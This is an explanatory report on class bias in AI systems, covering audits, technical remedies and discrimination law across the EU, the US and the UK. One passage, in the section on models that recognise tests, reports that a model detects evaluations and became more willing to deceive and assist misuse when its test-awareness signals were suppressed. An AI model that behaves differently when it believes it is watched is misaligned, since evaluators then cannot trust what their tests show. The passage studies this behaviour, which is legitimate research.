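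CrowS-Pairs, a benchmark from 2020, has a category for socioeconomic status. Each item is a pair of almost identical sentences, such as one that calls poor people lazy and one that calls rich people lazy. The test counts how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, which an unbiased model would do half the time. The score measures how likely a model rates these sentences as text, which may differ from how it behaves as a chatbot after post-training.

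Developers report different bias tests, which makes it hard to compare companies. The bias chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* safety report contains only one evaluation, of "first-person fairness", meaning how a chatbot treats the person using it. That evaluation is closer to everyday use than BBQ.

### When a cue suggests race as well as class

Counterfactual audits compare full responses, so they can measure behaviour that fixed benchmarks miss. But the one detail they change often carries several meanings, as in *Profile-associated financial and access-related framing in LLM-generated pediatric asthma referral plans* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

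In one study, researchers asked seven commercial chatbots to act as the family doctor of a five-year-old boy with poorly controlled asthma and write a plan for his referral and treatment. The boy was called either Liam Miller or DeShawn Washington, and lived in either Palo Alto, a rich city in California, or Indianola, a small town in Mississippi. His symptoms and test results were the same in every version. Each chatbot wrote 20 plans for each of the four combinations of name and place, making 560 plans across all seven chatbots.

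| Boy and home | Financial terms per 1,000 words | Plans mentioning travel or distance | Plans recommending a social worker or similar help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liam, Palo Alto | 2.00 | 67.9% | 27.9% |
| DeShawn, Palo Alto | 2.94 | 67.1% | 45.7% |
| Liam, Indianola | 4.73 | 99.3% | 70.7% |
| DeShawn, Indianola | 5.54 | 100.0% | 77.9% |

The financial terms included "copayment", "charity care" and "insurance". In a statistical model, the name DeShawn multiplied the rate of these terms by an estimated 1.47, and the Indianola address multiplied it by an estimated 2.40. If the two effects were independent, the rate for DeShawn in Indianola would have been about 3.5 times the rate for Liam in Palo Alto (1.47 × 2.40). It was actually about 2.8 times as high, so there was no sign that the two cues amplified each other.

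The audit can't establish that the chatbots assumed DeShawn was poor. The name may suggest race, and a model may associate race with income, insurance or discrimination in healthcare. The two towns differ in income, but also in public transport, likely insurance coverage and distance from specialists. To test for class bias, an auditor would need to keep the name and town fixed and change, say, the parents' jobs. The audit also used only one name and one town on each side, so the results could reflect something particular to Palo Alto.

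The differences are not necessarily harmful either. A family in rural Mississippi may be glad of help with travel, and recommending a social worker could get a child to a specialist sooner. Every plan named a leading hospital or specialist centre first, regardless of the boy. Liu and colleagues are more concerned that the chatbots mentioned obstacles without organising the plans around them. In 83.4% of the plans, no practical help with access came before the medical treatment.

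There is a case for bundling cues such as name and address, since real patients have both and a model responds to them together. An audit with realistic bundles can show that two families would get different plans, but it can't attribute the difference to their class.

### Answer order, repetition and unrealistic people

Many models favour whichever option comes first, which can also distort tests that ask a model to choose between two people. Running each test in both orders and averaging the results keeps this effect from being mistaken for class bias.

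Averaging can still understate a preference. Suppose a model chooses based on the order in which two people are listed in three-quarters of cases, and chooses the poorer person in the rest. If the order is balanced, it picks the poorer person in 62.5% of cases (0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 100%). The auditor would see a moderate preference, although the model favoured the poorer person every time the order didn't decide its choice.

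Large numbers of answers can also make a result look more certain than it is. In the asthma audit, the effect of the boy's name was highly significant when the researchers treated all 560 plans as independent. But 20 plans from one chatbot about one boy partly repeat each other. When the researchers averaged each set of 20, leaving 28 figures, the effect of the name pointed in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.071). The effect of the address remained. Audits that report hundreds of thousands of answers may also depend on a few dozen invented people. Adding more names and cases would strengthen them more than rerunning the same prompts.

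Invented people can also be unlike most real users. The audit of shopping agents, for example, included wealthy hourly workers. Such tests can show whether a model is able to respond to class. To estimate how often it does so in practice, auditors need real requests, or at least cues that are as faint and as correlated with one another as those in real life.

### Models that recognise a test

A description of a patient that ends with an abrupt remark about the patient's income looks like a bias test, and a model may recognize it as one. The commentary on Opus 4.8 reports that the model was right 79% of the time when the UK's AI Security Institute asked it to distinguish evaluations from real use, compared with 68% for the previous version.

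Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. Some evidence that this happens comes from outside bias research. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* recounts that Opus 4.8 became moderately more willing to assist with misuse and to deceive when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that represent being tested. The cause is uncertain, because in one case suppressing a meaningless signal reduced the model's remarks about being tested by roughly as much as suppressing the real ones did.

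There appears to be no published experiment on whether models treat poorer people differently when they recognise a test. If they do, the effect would be largest in audits openly labelled as tests, where models have sometimes favoured the poor. An auditor could check by putting the same class cue into an obvious test and into a real request with the personal details changed, then comparing the gap in treatment between richer and poorer people in each.

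### Should auditors measure people or their surroundings?

All of these methods compare individuals. In *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, Tang, London and colleagues (2026) argue that this misses much of what makes life unfair. They want researchers to measure social determinants as well, meaning conditions that people in one place or institution share, such as school funding, pollution or access to a hospital. A postcode doesn't qualify because it is only a label for an area, not a condition that a government can improve, such as the quality of local schools.

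People with the same race and sex can live in very different conditions. Tang and colleagues grouped areas of California by a deprivation index and found that the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. An average for all African American women would hide these large differences. The areas did not necessarily cause them, since people who earn more can afford to move somewhere better.

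Their second example is closer to a decision that a health system could change. They examined about 54,000 breast-screening records from one American hospital group that used the same screening guideline everywhere. White women in the poorer areas were first screened more than three years later, on average, than those in the richer areas. In a simulation, giving women in the poorer areas the richer areas' pattern of screening ages raised early detections from 1,367 to 1,461 per 10,000 screenings, or about 7%. The simulation leaves out genetic and other risks, and the researchers don't claim that it identifies the cause of the delay.

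They also use a mathematical model of college admissions to argue that correcting for race alone can hurt other disadvantaged people. Suppose a college with 100 places raises the number reserved for a minority from 20 to 30. Poor applicants outside the minority, who may have attended the same underfunded schools, now compete with richer applicants for 70 places instead of 80. The model assumes that race has no effect on applicants' preparation once their region is known, so it leaves out discrimination within a school or town, which is one reason for considering race.

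The paper suggests Social Determinant Parity, which would compare a model's results across areas with different levels of deprivation or access to services, and track those results as conditions change. This is often impossible with standard research data. The Adult dataset contains no addresses, and researchers have removed location from other datasets. Exact addresses also threaten people's privacy, so the paper recommends keeping them in restricted storage and giving developers only derived figures, such as a deprivation score.

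In the calculation itself, a deprivation score seems to be just one more column to put into the usual fairness formulas. Tang and colleagues argue that the purpose is different, because the audit should identify conditions to change as well as differences for a model to remove. The developer of a triage model can't build a clinic or fund a school, but it can report that its model works less well in areas with few doctors, and a hospital or government can then act on that.

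Measuring a household's surroundings can't replace measuring the household itself, because the two correlate only weakly. An auditor with both kinds of data could compare rich and poor households in the same area to see whether a model responds to a family's own economic position, then compare households with the same income in different areas to see whether it responds to where the family lives.

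## Which technical remedies reduce the bias, and at what cost?

Developers can try to reduce socioeconomic bias at any stage, from collecting photographs and recordings to adjusting the answers a finished system gives. Most published remedies narrow a gap in at least one test, but many make something else worse, or work for one model and fail for another. Researchers have tested few of them on class itself, so some of the best evidence concerns gender, nationality or dialect. If the bias comes from what the system is trained to predict, as it did when hospitals predicted spending instead of illness, the developer has to change that target.

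### Paying people for pictures and speech

Developers who lack photographs of ordinary homes can pay people to take them. *GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes 61,940 photos of 40 kinds of object, such as stoves, dustbins and toothbrushes, taken by more than 4,500 paid workers in six world regions. The photos cost $1.08 each, or about $67,000 in all, not counting the researchers' time. Adding them to a standard training collection improved results on Dollar Street by 9.0%, averaged across all its homes rather than just the poorest.

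The project recruited workers by region, not income, and they needed a phone that could run the company's app. They also had instructions to take well-lit photos with the object in full view, although dark rooms and partly hidden objects often cause image systems to fail in poorer homes. A project aimed at those homes would need different instructions.

Photos seem to help most when they come from the kind of home where people will use the system. On 13 kinds of object, a model trained on 250 Dollar Street photos did as well on the rest of Dollar Street as one trained on 3,000 GeoDE photos. When tested on GeoDE, a model trained on all 4,788 Dollar Street photos of those objects did worse than one trained on 250 GeoDE photos. Part of the advantage of training and testing on the same dataset may come from having photos of the same homes in both the training and test sets.

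At $1.08 per image, paying for 400 million photos, the number CLIP was trained on, would cost $432 million, so paid photos can supplement scraped ones but hardly replace them. Keeping web images with non-English captions is much cheaper, but it narrowed the gap between income groups on Dollar Street by only about a sixth.

*Methods to Increase the Amount of Data for Speech Recognition* (Ayrapetyan, Kostandian et al., 2025) compared several sources of Armenian and Georgian recordings. Paying people to record themselves gave the best balance of cost and quality, ahead of volunteers, audiobooks and recordings without transcripts. There appears to be no published price per speaker for recordings from poorer people.

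Some projects recruit data contributors directly. *Unsung Challenges of Building and Deploying Language Technologies* (2019) describes Project Karya, which gives low-income people in India digital work that adds to their daily wage, and cites promising results on the quality of data collected in rural areas. In Kenya, a team used a grant to pay small stipends to people who contributed text and speech in their home languages, Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo. But *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) explains that transcribers replaced any words from other languages, so the transcripts don't show how people mix languages in conversation, which a speech recogniser would have to handle.

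Fair pay is also hard to define. For *Don't Rule Out Monolingual Speakers* (2021), researchers paid Indian workers $1.20 an hour to describe pictures in Hindi or Tamil, and American workers $12 an hour to describe them in English. The Indian rate was above Delhi's minimum wage of $1, and paying local rates lets a project collect more data on the same budget. But the Indian workers earned a tenth as much for similar work.

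Unlike web scrapers, Ramaswamy and colleagues obtained explicit permission to use the photos for machine learning. Only 0.78% of the photos contained identifying information. Permission is less reassuring when the contributor badly needs the money or can't foresee the uses. A cleaner who sells an hour of recorded speech may improve speech recognition for her neighbours, but the same recordings could be used to train another system to guess class from an accent.

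### Giving some records more weight

Reweighting makes a model learn more from some training records and less from others, without collecting new ones. A common method gives each record this weight:

weight = records expected if the outcome were unrelated to class / records observed

Suppose a lender has decided 100 loan applications, half of them from poorer people, and approved 40. If class made no difference, 20 of the approvals would have gone to each group.

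| Past decision | Observed | Expected | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer, approved | 10 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Poorer, refused | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Richer, approved | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Richer, refused | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |

After weighting, both groups have an approval rate of 40%, so the model is less likely to associate poverty with refusal. But the data still include only ten approved poorer applicants. If none of them was a market trader paid in cash, doubling their weight adds no information about market traders. If the lender had never approved a poorer applicant, there would be no approvals to give extra weight. The method also assumes that the two groups should have had the same approval rate, which would be wrong if a smaller share of the poorer applicants could afford the loan.

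Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the model used 15 data points, and an employee checked the applications it selected. The city wanted to reduce bias by nationality among applicants who were nearly all poor, so this was not a test of class bias. The case is still valuable because journalists could follow the model from development into real use.

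Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* shows that the city's original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of Dutch citizens. The model had learned from past investigations, so the city reweighted those cases. It gave more weight to people with Western nationalities whose applications had deserved investigation, and to people with non-Western nationalities whose applications had not. On past applications, this almost equalised the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged.

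The city then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. Dutch citizens were more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations, but each one was hardly any more likely to find a problem. Amsterdam shelved the model that November.

More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while the city's usual process flagged only about 7% of people on welfare. This difference may explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why the bias changed direction.

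Reweighting had costs even before the pilot. The original model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and the correction for nationality widened that gap. It also made flags less equally reliable. For any group:

share wrongly flagged = share flagged × share of flags that are wrong

The original model flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants, and 33.3% of those flags were wrong. It flagged 34.6% of Dutch applicants, and 39.6% of those flags were wrong. If it still flagged the same share of each group but wrongly flagged only 13.7% of non-Dutch applicants, the same share as for Dutch applicants, 25.8% of non-Dutch flags would be wrong, compared with 39.6% of Dutch flags. A flag would then be much weaker evidence against a Dutch applicant than against a non-Dutch one. Lighthouse Reports notes that some such trade-off is unavoidable when the groups really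 differ in how often their applications deserve investigation.

### Retraining a model to drop a stereotype

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning to weaken the association between women and poverty. One of their questions asks who often has difficulty repaying a loan, women or men.

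The simplest approach is to train the model to make the stereotyped answer less likely, but this can go too far. A model that starts with a 70% probability for "women" and 30% for "men" might end with 30% and 70%, which is an equally large bias in the opposite direction. The researchers therefore added a penalty:

penalty = (P(stereotyped answer) − P(opposite answer))²

The penalty is 0.16 both before and after that reversal. It is zero only when the two answers are equally likely, so training does not reward overshooting. Another part of the training keeps the model's predictions on neutral text close to what they were before.

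Arzaghi and colleagues tested the method on three open models, which then made predictions about credit, employment and income. In most settings, the models treated men and women more equally, with no significant loss of accuracy. This is encouraging because training on stereotypes about money carried over to financial decisions. But the penalty would make little sense for class itself, because a model that rated rich and poor people equally likely to struggle with a loan would be wrong.

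In *Mitigating the Risk of Health Inequity Exacerbated by Large Language Models*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two open models to represent a medical case in much the same way with or without an irrelevant social label, such as "low income". The models then answered medical questions and ranked clinical trials for patients, scoring higher on the ranking task when suitable trials were near the top of the list.

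| Test | No label, before | Low income, before | No label, after | Low income, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong medical answers, Llama 3 | 20.6% | 18.4% | 19.3% | 12.7% |
| Wrong medical answers, Mistral | 19.9% | 19.8% | 18.6% | 14.2% |
| Trial-matching score, Llama 3 | 68.8% | 81.3% | 70.3% | 89.8% |
| Trial-matching score, Mistral | 69.5% | 73.4% | 71.1% | 56.7% |

After training, low-income patients got better results in three of the four rows. But the aim was for the label to make no difference, and in every row it made more difference than before. In Mistral's trial matching, low-income patients went from 3.9 points above unlabelled patients to 14.4 points below them. The paper reports that two measures of unfairness fell by about 28% and 32% in Llama 3, but these are averages over many traits. Llama 3's trial-matching score for disabled patients fell from 79.1% to 59.9%.

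The same training can also have opposite effects on different models. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied culture rather than class, fine-tuned each of two models on the five descriptions of people whose answers that model had imitated worst. The mismatch with real people's answers fell by an average of 16.8% in Bielik-11B and rose by 13.9% in Qwen3-4B, although the rise was not statistically significant.

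Ordinary post-training can overcorrect too. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites research in which post-trained models favoured female and Black job applicants and disfavoured disabled ones, effects that were much weaker in models without post-training. If the pattern also holds for class, it could help explain why a GPT-5 model preferred service workers to executives. The paper also cites a finding that extra training on people's preferences reduced explicit bias but not implicit bias.

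A newer method, activation steering, adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its trained weights. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested it on six models that preferred Standard American English. Steering cut one measure of that preference by 7% to 21%, compared with 3% to 10% for fine-tuning, and largely preserved the models' fluency in Standard American English. In Phi-4, one of the models that improved most, about four-fifths of the preference remained. Nobody appears to have tried steering on working-class varieties of English.

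### Adding a sentence to the prompt

Changing the prompt is the easiest remedy to try. For image searches, *Uplifting Lower-Income Data* tested prompts that mention a place or its wealth, such as "This is a photo of cutlery from Cameroon" or "from a poor country". The table shows what percentage of the relevant photos in the poorer half of the Dollar Street dataset each model found.

| Model | Plain prompt | Country added | "Poor" wording added |
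|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB-SigLIP | 30.3% | 41.6% | 32.1% |
| Multilingual CLIP | 22.2% | 44.9% | 28.6% |
| OpenAI's CLIP | 25.4% | 45.0% | 30.0% |

All three models improved, and adding a country to the prompt helped far more than mentioning poverty. Translating the prompt into a language spoken where the photo came from usually made results worse. With NLLB-SigLIP, English prompts did better than translated ones on photos from poorer homes in 35 of 39 countries.

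When NLLB-SigLIP's prompts named poor countries, the share of photos it found rose by 9.7 percentage points for the poorest quarter of homes but fell by 22.5 points for the richest quarter. Some loss was likely because each search in the test returned a fixed number of photos. A developer could run the plain and altered searches separately and combine the results, but this would mean checking more wrong photos.

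These prompts are most useful for assembling a training set. They retrieved photos of pit latrines and of leaves used as toilet paper, which plain prompts had missed. But they can't retrieve photos that aren't in the collection, and a phone app that identifies objects for blind people would need the user's location in advance to use them.

Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested whether adding a sentence to the prompt reduces bias in medical advice. The sentence asked the model to consider what it would conclude if the irrelevant facts were different or removed. They wrote one case about diagnosing seizures and one about treating epilepsy, each with a high-status and a low-status patient. Six models answered each version ten times with the added sentence and ten times without it, for 480 answers in all. The table shows how many percentage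 points more often each model was right about the high-status patient.

| Model | Diagnosis, before | Diagnosis, after | Treatment, before | Treatment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70 | 0 | 70 | −10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70 | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 60 | −10 | −20 | 30 |
| Kimi K2 | 40 | 50 | −10 | 20 |
| Average | 45 | 27 | 25 | 8 |

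The averages improved, and overall accuracy rose from 36% to 55% for diagnosis and from 51% to 63% for treatment. But the diagnosis gap grew in three of the six models. With the extra sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.5's diagnostic accuracy for the low-status patient fell from 30% to zero. Grok's diagnosis gap closed mainly because its accuracy for the high-status patient fell from 60% to 10%. Claude Opus 4.5 had started with no gap only because it misdiagnosed both patients every time.

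The cases also differed in much more than class. In the diagnosis case, the high-status patient was a male banker from Texas, and the low-status patient was an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. Sex may be medically relevant here, because seizures without epilepsy are more common in women. The experiment shows that a prompt can greatly change the result, but with only one case of each kind and ten answers per version, it does not show how reliably a prompt reduces class bias.

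In *Algorithmic fairness in AI-based fitness advice*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a DeepSeek model profiles of 108 invented users, matched so that their health stayed the same while their income, insurance or home county changed. They scored each exercise plan on its cost and its need for transport, a gym or equipment. Plans for users in richer counties were more demanding on this scale, by an average of 0.306 points. Telling the model to follow official activity guidelines barely changed the gap (0.291). Also telling it to avoid stereotypes and offer low-cost options cut the gap to 0.139.

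Asking for low-cost options also made plans less likely to meet the guidelines. With the guideline prompt alone, 25% of plans passed a basic check on the amount and intensity of exercise. That fell to 4.6% when the prompt also asked for low-cost options, and was 1.9% with neither instruction.

On a smaller set of 36 users, the low-cost prompt cut the gap from 0.875 to 0.208 in Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and from 0.417 to 0.292 in GPT-5.4 mini. GLM-5's plans became less demanding on average, but its gap stayed at 0.750. The scores measure what the plans required, and no real users tried to follow them.

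### Correcting what comes out

Bao and colleagues recovered the lost guideline scores by choosing between finished plans, a method called reranking. For each user, a program compared the plan from the guideline prompt with the plan from the low-cost prompt. If only one passed the guideline check, the program chose that plan; otherwise, it chose the less demanding one. The gap between richer and poorer counties stayed at 0.139, while the share of plans that passed the check returned to 25%. Reranking can't improve the plans themselves, however, and three-quarters of those chosen still failed.

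Other corrections change a model's scores or decisions for particular groups. An organisation can use them on a product it has bought and can't retrain, but the correction depends on identifying which group needs help. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) tested such corrections on systems that predict which students are at risk. One method treated whichever group had the fewest members as disadvantaged. At a school where most students are poor, it would favour the richer minority, so the school needs to specify the disadvantaged group itself.

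Small groups cause another problem. *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2026), which concerns estimates of how much different people benefit from an intervention, warns that a simple correction may respond to random noise and widen the differences between groups. Suppose a model scores poorer applicants two points too low, but the lender has so few records of them that its estimate of this bias is typically wrong by four points. Correcting by the full estimate would replace a two-point error with one that is typically four points. To keep the average squared error as small as possible, the lender should apply only part of the correction:

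part to apply = bias² / (bias² + estimation error²)

Here the fraction is 4 / (4 + 16), or a fifth, so the typical error falls only from 2 points to about 1.8. A lender with few records of poorer people can therefore do little to reduce the error by adjusting scores, and has to collect better evidence.

### Should a model know what someone can afford?

The epilepsy prompt instructed models to disregard a patient's circumstances, while the fitness prompt instructed them to pay more attention to cost. Each prompt narrowed a gap, but the two reflect different ideas of fairness.

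Hiding a person's status is attractive when status doesn't affect the right answer, as when diagnosing the cause of a seizure. A counterfactual audit also makes it easy to check whether the hiding worked. But other details can still reveal status. For example, a user's job can reveal it to a shopping agent that has no access to the user's finances.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that researchers have relied too much on treating all groups identically. Of 37 fairness benchmarks they reviewed, 32 rewarded models for ignoring differences between groups. They wrote 16,000 questions, half of which required a model to recognise a real difference, such as that between a hijab and a baseball cap when judging whether an employer must make an exception to a hat ban. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 95% on older fairness tests but seldom reached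 75% on the new questions.

Wang and colleagues found that prompts telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising real differences. For example, a model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in a job would then deny it. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences made them treat groups differently even when they shouldn't have. Wang and colleagues doubt that any single prompt can make a model recognise when a difference matters. They did not report results by type of group, so the size of the effect for class is unknown.

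Models may do better if they first identify any relevant difference between groups and only then decide what to do about it. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), this two-step method beat single-step methods across ten models and four benchmarks. For a patient with little money, a model could first establish that income is irrelevant to the diagnosis but relevant to whether she can afford the prescription. Nobody appears to have tested the method on such cases.

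Health advice that ignores cost can be useless to a poor patient. If a chatbot recommends a gym programme to a woman with no car and no spare money, she may do no exercise at all. But adapting advice to a patient's poverty is also risky. ChatGPT Health connects medical records to OpenAI's chatbot. In *Solidarity or Segregation?*, an essay on the service, Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues (2026) argue that such adaptation could make dangerous rationing of care seem legitimate. For instance, an uninsured man might ask how to make his insulin last until payday. Advice on stretching the doses would fit his budget but could kill him, so a good answer would direct him to urgent care and emergency supplies.

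Bao and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that cheaper options should add to a person's choice of suitable treatments, not replace them with the cheapest. In practice, a model could select the best treatment without using the patient's income, then use her budget to find ways to get it. If she still can't afford it, the output could include a cheaper treatment and an explanation of what she would lose by choosing it. She could also enter her budget herself, so that the model doesn't infer it from her job or address. An auditor would then expect rich and poor patients to get the same diagnosis and be told about the same preferred treatment, even if their final plans differed.

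## Does the law forbid AI systems to discriminate by class?

Many discrimination laws do not cover class, so companies often have no legal duty to correct a bias against poorer people. These laws list protected grounds, the traits that an employer, landlord or lender must not hold against someone. The lists nearly always include sex, race, religion and disability but often leave out income, education and occupation.

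Suppose a tenant-screening program turns down two equally poor applicants because of their postcode. Most people who live there are Black, and so is one of the applicants. In many countries, the Black applicant could claim indirect discrimination (called disparate impact in the US), which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without a good enough reason. The other applicant, who is white, can't argue that the rule disadvantages poor people, because poverty isn't a protected ground. He may have only the rights that everybody has, such as the right to find out what information the company holds about him.

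### The EU Charter and the equality directives

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on an open-ended list of grounds that includes social origin and property. But the Charter binds only the EU's own institutions, and member states when they implement EU law, so it is of little direct use against a private landlord. Private landlords and employers come under the equality directives, which member states must write into national law. The directives cover sex, race and ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but not class. The European Convention on Human Rights also lists property and social origin, but people bring claims under it against governments, not companies.

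Some member states go further. Roy and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which 10 of the 27 protected a ground related to class. Bulgaria, Greece, Lithuania and Romania protected social status. Belgium, Croatia, Hungary and Slovakia protected social origin along with property or financial status. Slovenia protected social standing and economic situation, and France protected economic vulnerability. The count may now be out of date.

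France made socioeconomic disadvantage a prohibited ground of discrimination in 2016, after a public debate about museum guards who had made a poor family leave because of how the family smelled. In *Banning discrimination on grounds of socioeconomic disadvantage* (De Schutter, 2022), Olivier De Schutter, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, describes cases in which the French ombudsman has used this ground, including a school canteen that served a different meal to children whose parents hadn't paid and a mayor who refused to enrol children from an informal settlement. The pending case over France's family-benefits score may show how far discrimination law applies to algorithms.

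Consumer credit is an exception to the gap in EU law. A 2023 directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, forbids lenders to discriminate on any ground in Article 21 of the Charter, including property and social origin, when they set the conditions for granting credit. Lenders can still offer different conditions if objective criteria justify them, so they can turn down someone who can't afford the repayments. If a lender assesses an applicant automatically, the applicant can ask for a person to explain and review the decision. The directive does not cover mortgages.

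### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks, and two of its bans bear on class. One is on social scoring, which means rating people over time by their behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies if the score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour. A housing office that moved families down its waiting list because their children had missed school could fall under it. An ordinary credit score that a lender bases on past repayments and uses for loans usually would not.

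The other ban concerns AI that exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. It would cover, for example, a chatbot that worked out who was desperate for money and pushed them towards a ruinous loan. This ban names economic position directly, but it covers manipulation, not refusals. It would probably not reach an agent that merely recommends more expensive flights to users who look rich.

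The Act's rules for high-risk systems are more relevant to the usual problem. Its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, decisions about essential public benefits, hiring, education, and pricing for life and health insurance. The credit scoring entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud. The table gives the dates as amended in 2026, taken from the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

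| Part of the Act | Examples | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans | Social scoring, exploiting someone's economic situation | 2 February 2025 |
| Listed high-risk uses | Credit scores, public benefits, hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Some medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The listed uses would otherwise have come under the rules in August 2026. They were delayed partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that developers need. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that they mainly give the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but a person refused a loan by an algorithm in 2026 might object that its protections come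 too late.

Once the EU AI Act's high-risk rules apply, developers will have to use data that represent the people a system will affect. They will also have to check the data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It is debatable whether this includes class bias. The EU's equality directives do not prohibit class discrimination, so a developer of hiring software might check only for bias by sex, race and the other grounds the directives cover. But the EU Charter makes freedom from discrimination by property and social origin a fundamental right, which suggests the developer should check for class bias too.

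People will also have a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them. An explanation may reveal that a postcode lowered someone's score, but it doesn't make using the postcode unlawful.

### Public-assistance income in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as amended in 1976, forbids American lenders to discriminate against applicants because some or all of their income comes from "any public assistance program". This protects the source of an applicant's income, not the amount. If two people each have $1,900 a month, one from wages and the other from disability benefits, a lender can't refuse the second because the money comes from benefits, but it can refuse both if $1,900 is too little to repay the loan.

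Until 2026, the regulation under the Act also included an "effects test", which allowed disparate-impact claims. The regulation's official commentary warned that the test could be used to challenge neutral factors in credit-scoring systems. For example, if a scoring model deducted points from people who used prepaid cards, and many of them used the cards to receive benefits, benefit recipients could have challenged the deduction without proving that the lender meant to penalise them.

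The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the effects test in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The agency argues mainly that the Act's text has no language about effects, unlike other laws under which the Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the original regulation, had relied instead on congressional reports. One of these, from the Senate, stated that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this Act allows such claims, so judges could still disagree with the CFPB.

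The rule took effect on 21 July 2026. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it (*CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, by the law firm Husch Blackwell, 2026). On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). This was the second such lawsuit, and neither appears to have produced a ruling by early December.

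Other federal agencies have made similar changes:

- In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, which covers organisations that receive federal money, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026).
- In January 2026 the housing department, HUD (2026), proposed to drop its own disparate-impact rules. It does not appear to have made the change final.
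- In August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

In housing, private lawsuits remain possible because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Act covers race, colour, religion, sex, disability, family status and national origin, but not income, so it can help a poor applicant only if the rule that excludes her also falls more heavily on one of those groups. A successful claim about race could remove a rule based on postcode for everyone, so the federal retreat matters for class even though most of these laws never mentioned it.

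Because income isn't protected, lenders can also favour poorer people. The new rule stops them from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, according to the CFPB's online copy of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*. Low income isn't on that list, so a bank could still offer cheaper mortgages to households below a certain income.

### State laws on algorithms and prices

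American states have their own discrimination laws, and in September 2026 fourteen state attorneys general said in guidance that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Several states have also passed laws about algorithms, but these mostly rely on the same lists of protected grounds.

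Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for those groups. An employer whose software used ZIP codes to screen out Black applicants would break this law. If the software screened out poor applicants of every race equally, the law would probably not protect them. Colorado passed a broader law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and postponed it the following year. That law named a dozen protected traits, including limited proficiency in English, but not income.

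Some rules instead give rights to everyone. From January 2027, California regulations will require many businesses to tell people when they use automated technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs or housing, and to explain those decisions on request.

Since November 2025, New York has required most sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Sellers can still charge more to people who seem rich, or to people who seem too poor to shop around. The law covers only prices, so it would not apply to an agent that recommends different flights to two users from the same price list.

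### Britain's duty on public bodies

Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects nine characteristics, and class isn't one of them. But the Act's first section contains a socio-economic duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their strategic decisions could reduce the inequalities of outcome that result from socioeconomic disadvantage.

The duty has applied in Scotland since April 2018, as the Fairer Scotland Duty, and in Wales since March 2021. Successive governments did not bring it into force in England. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to introduce it there, and in 2025 it asked for evidence on how to do so.

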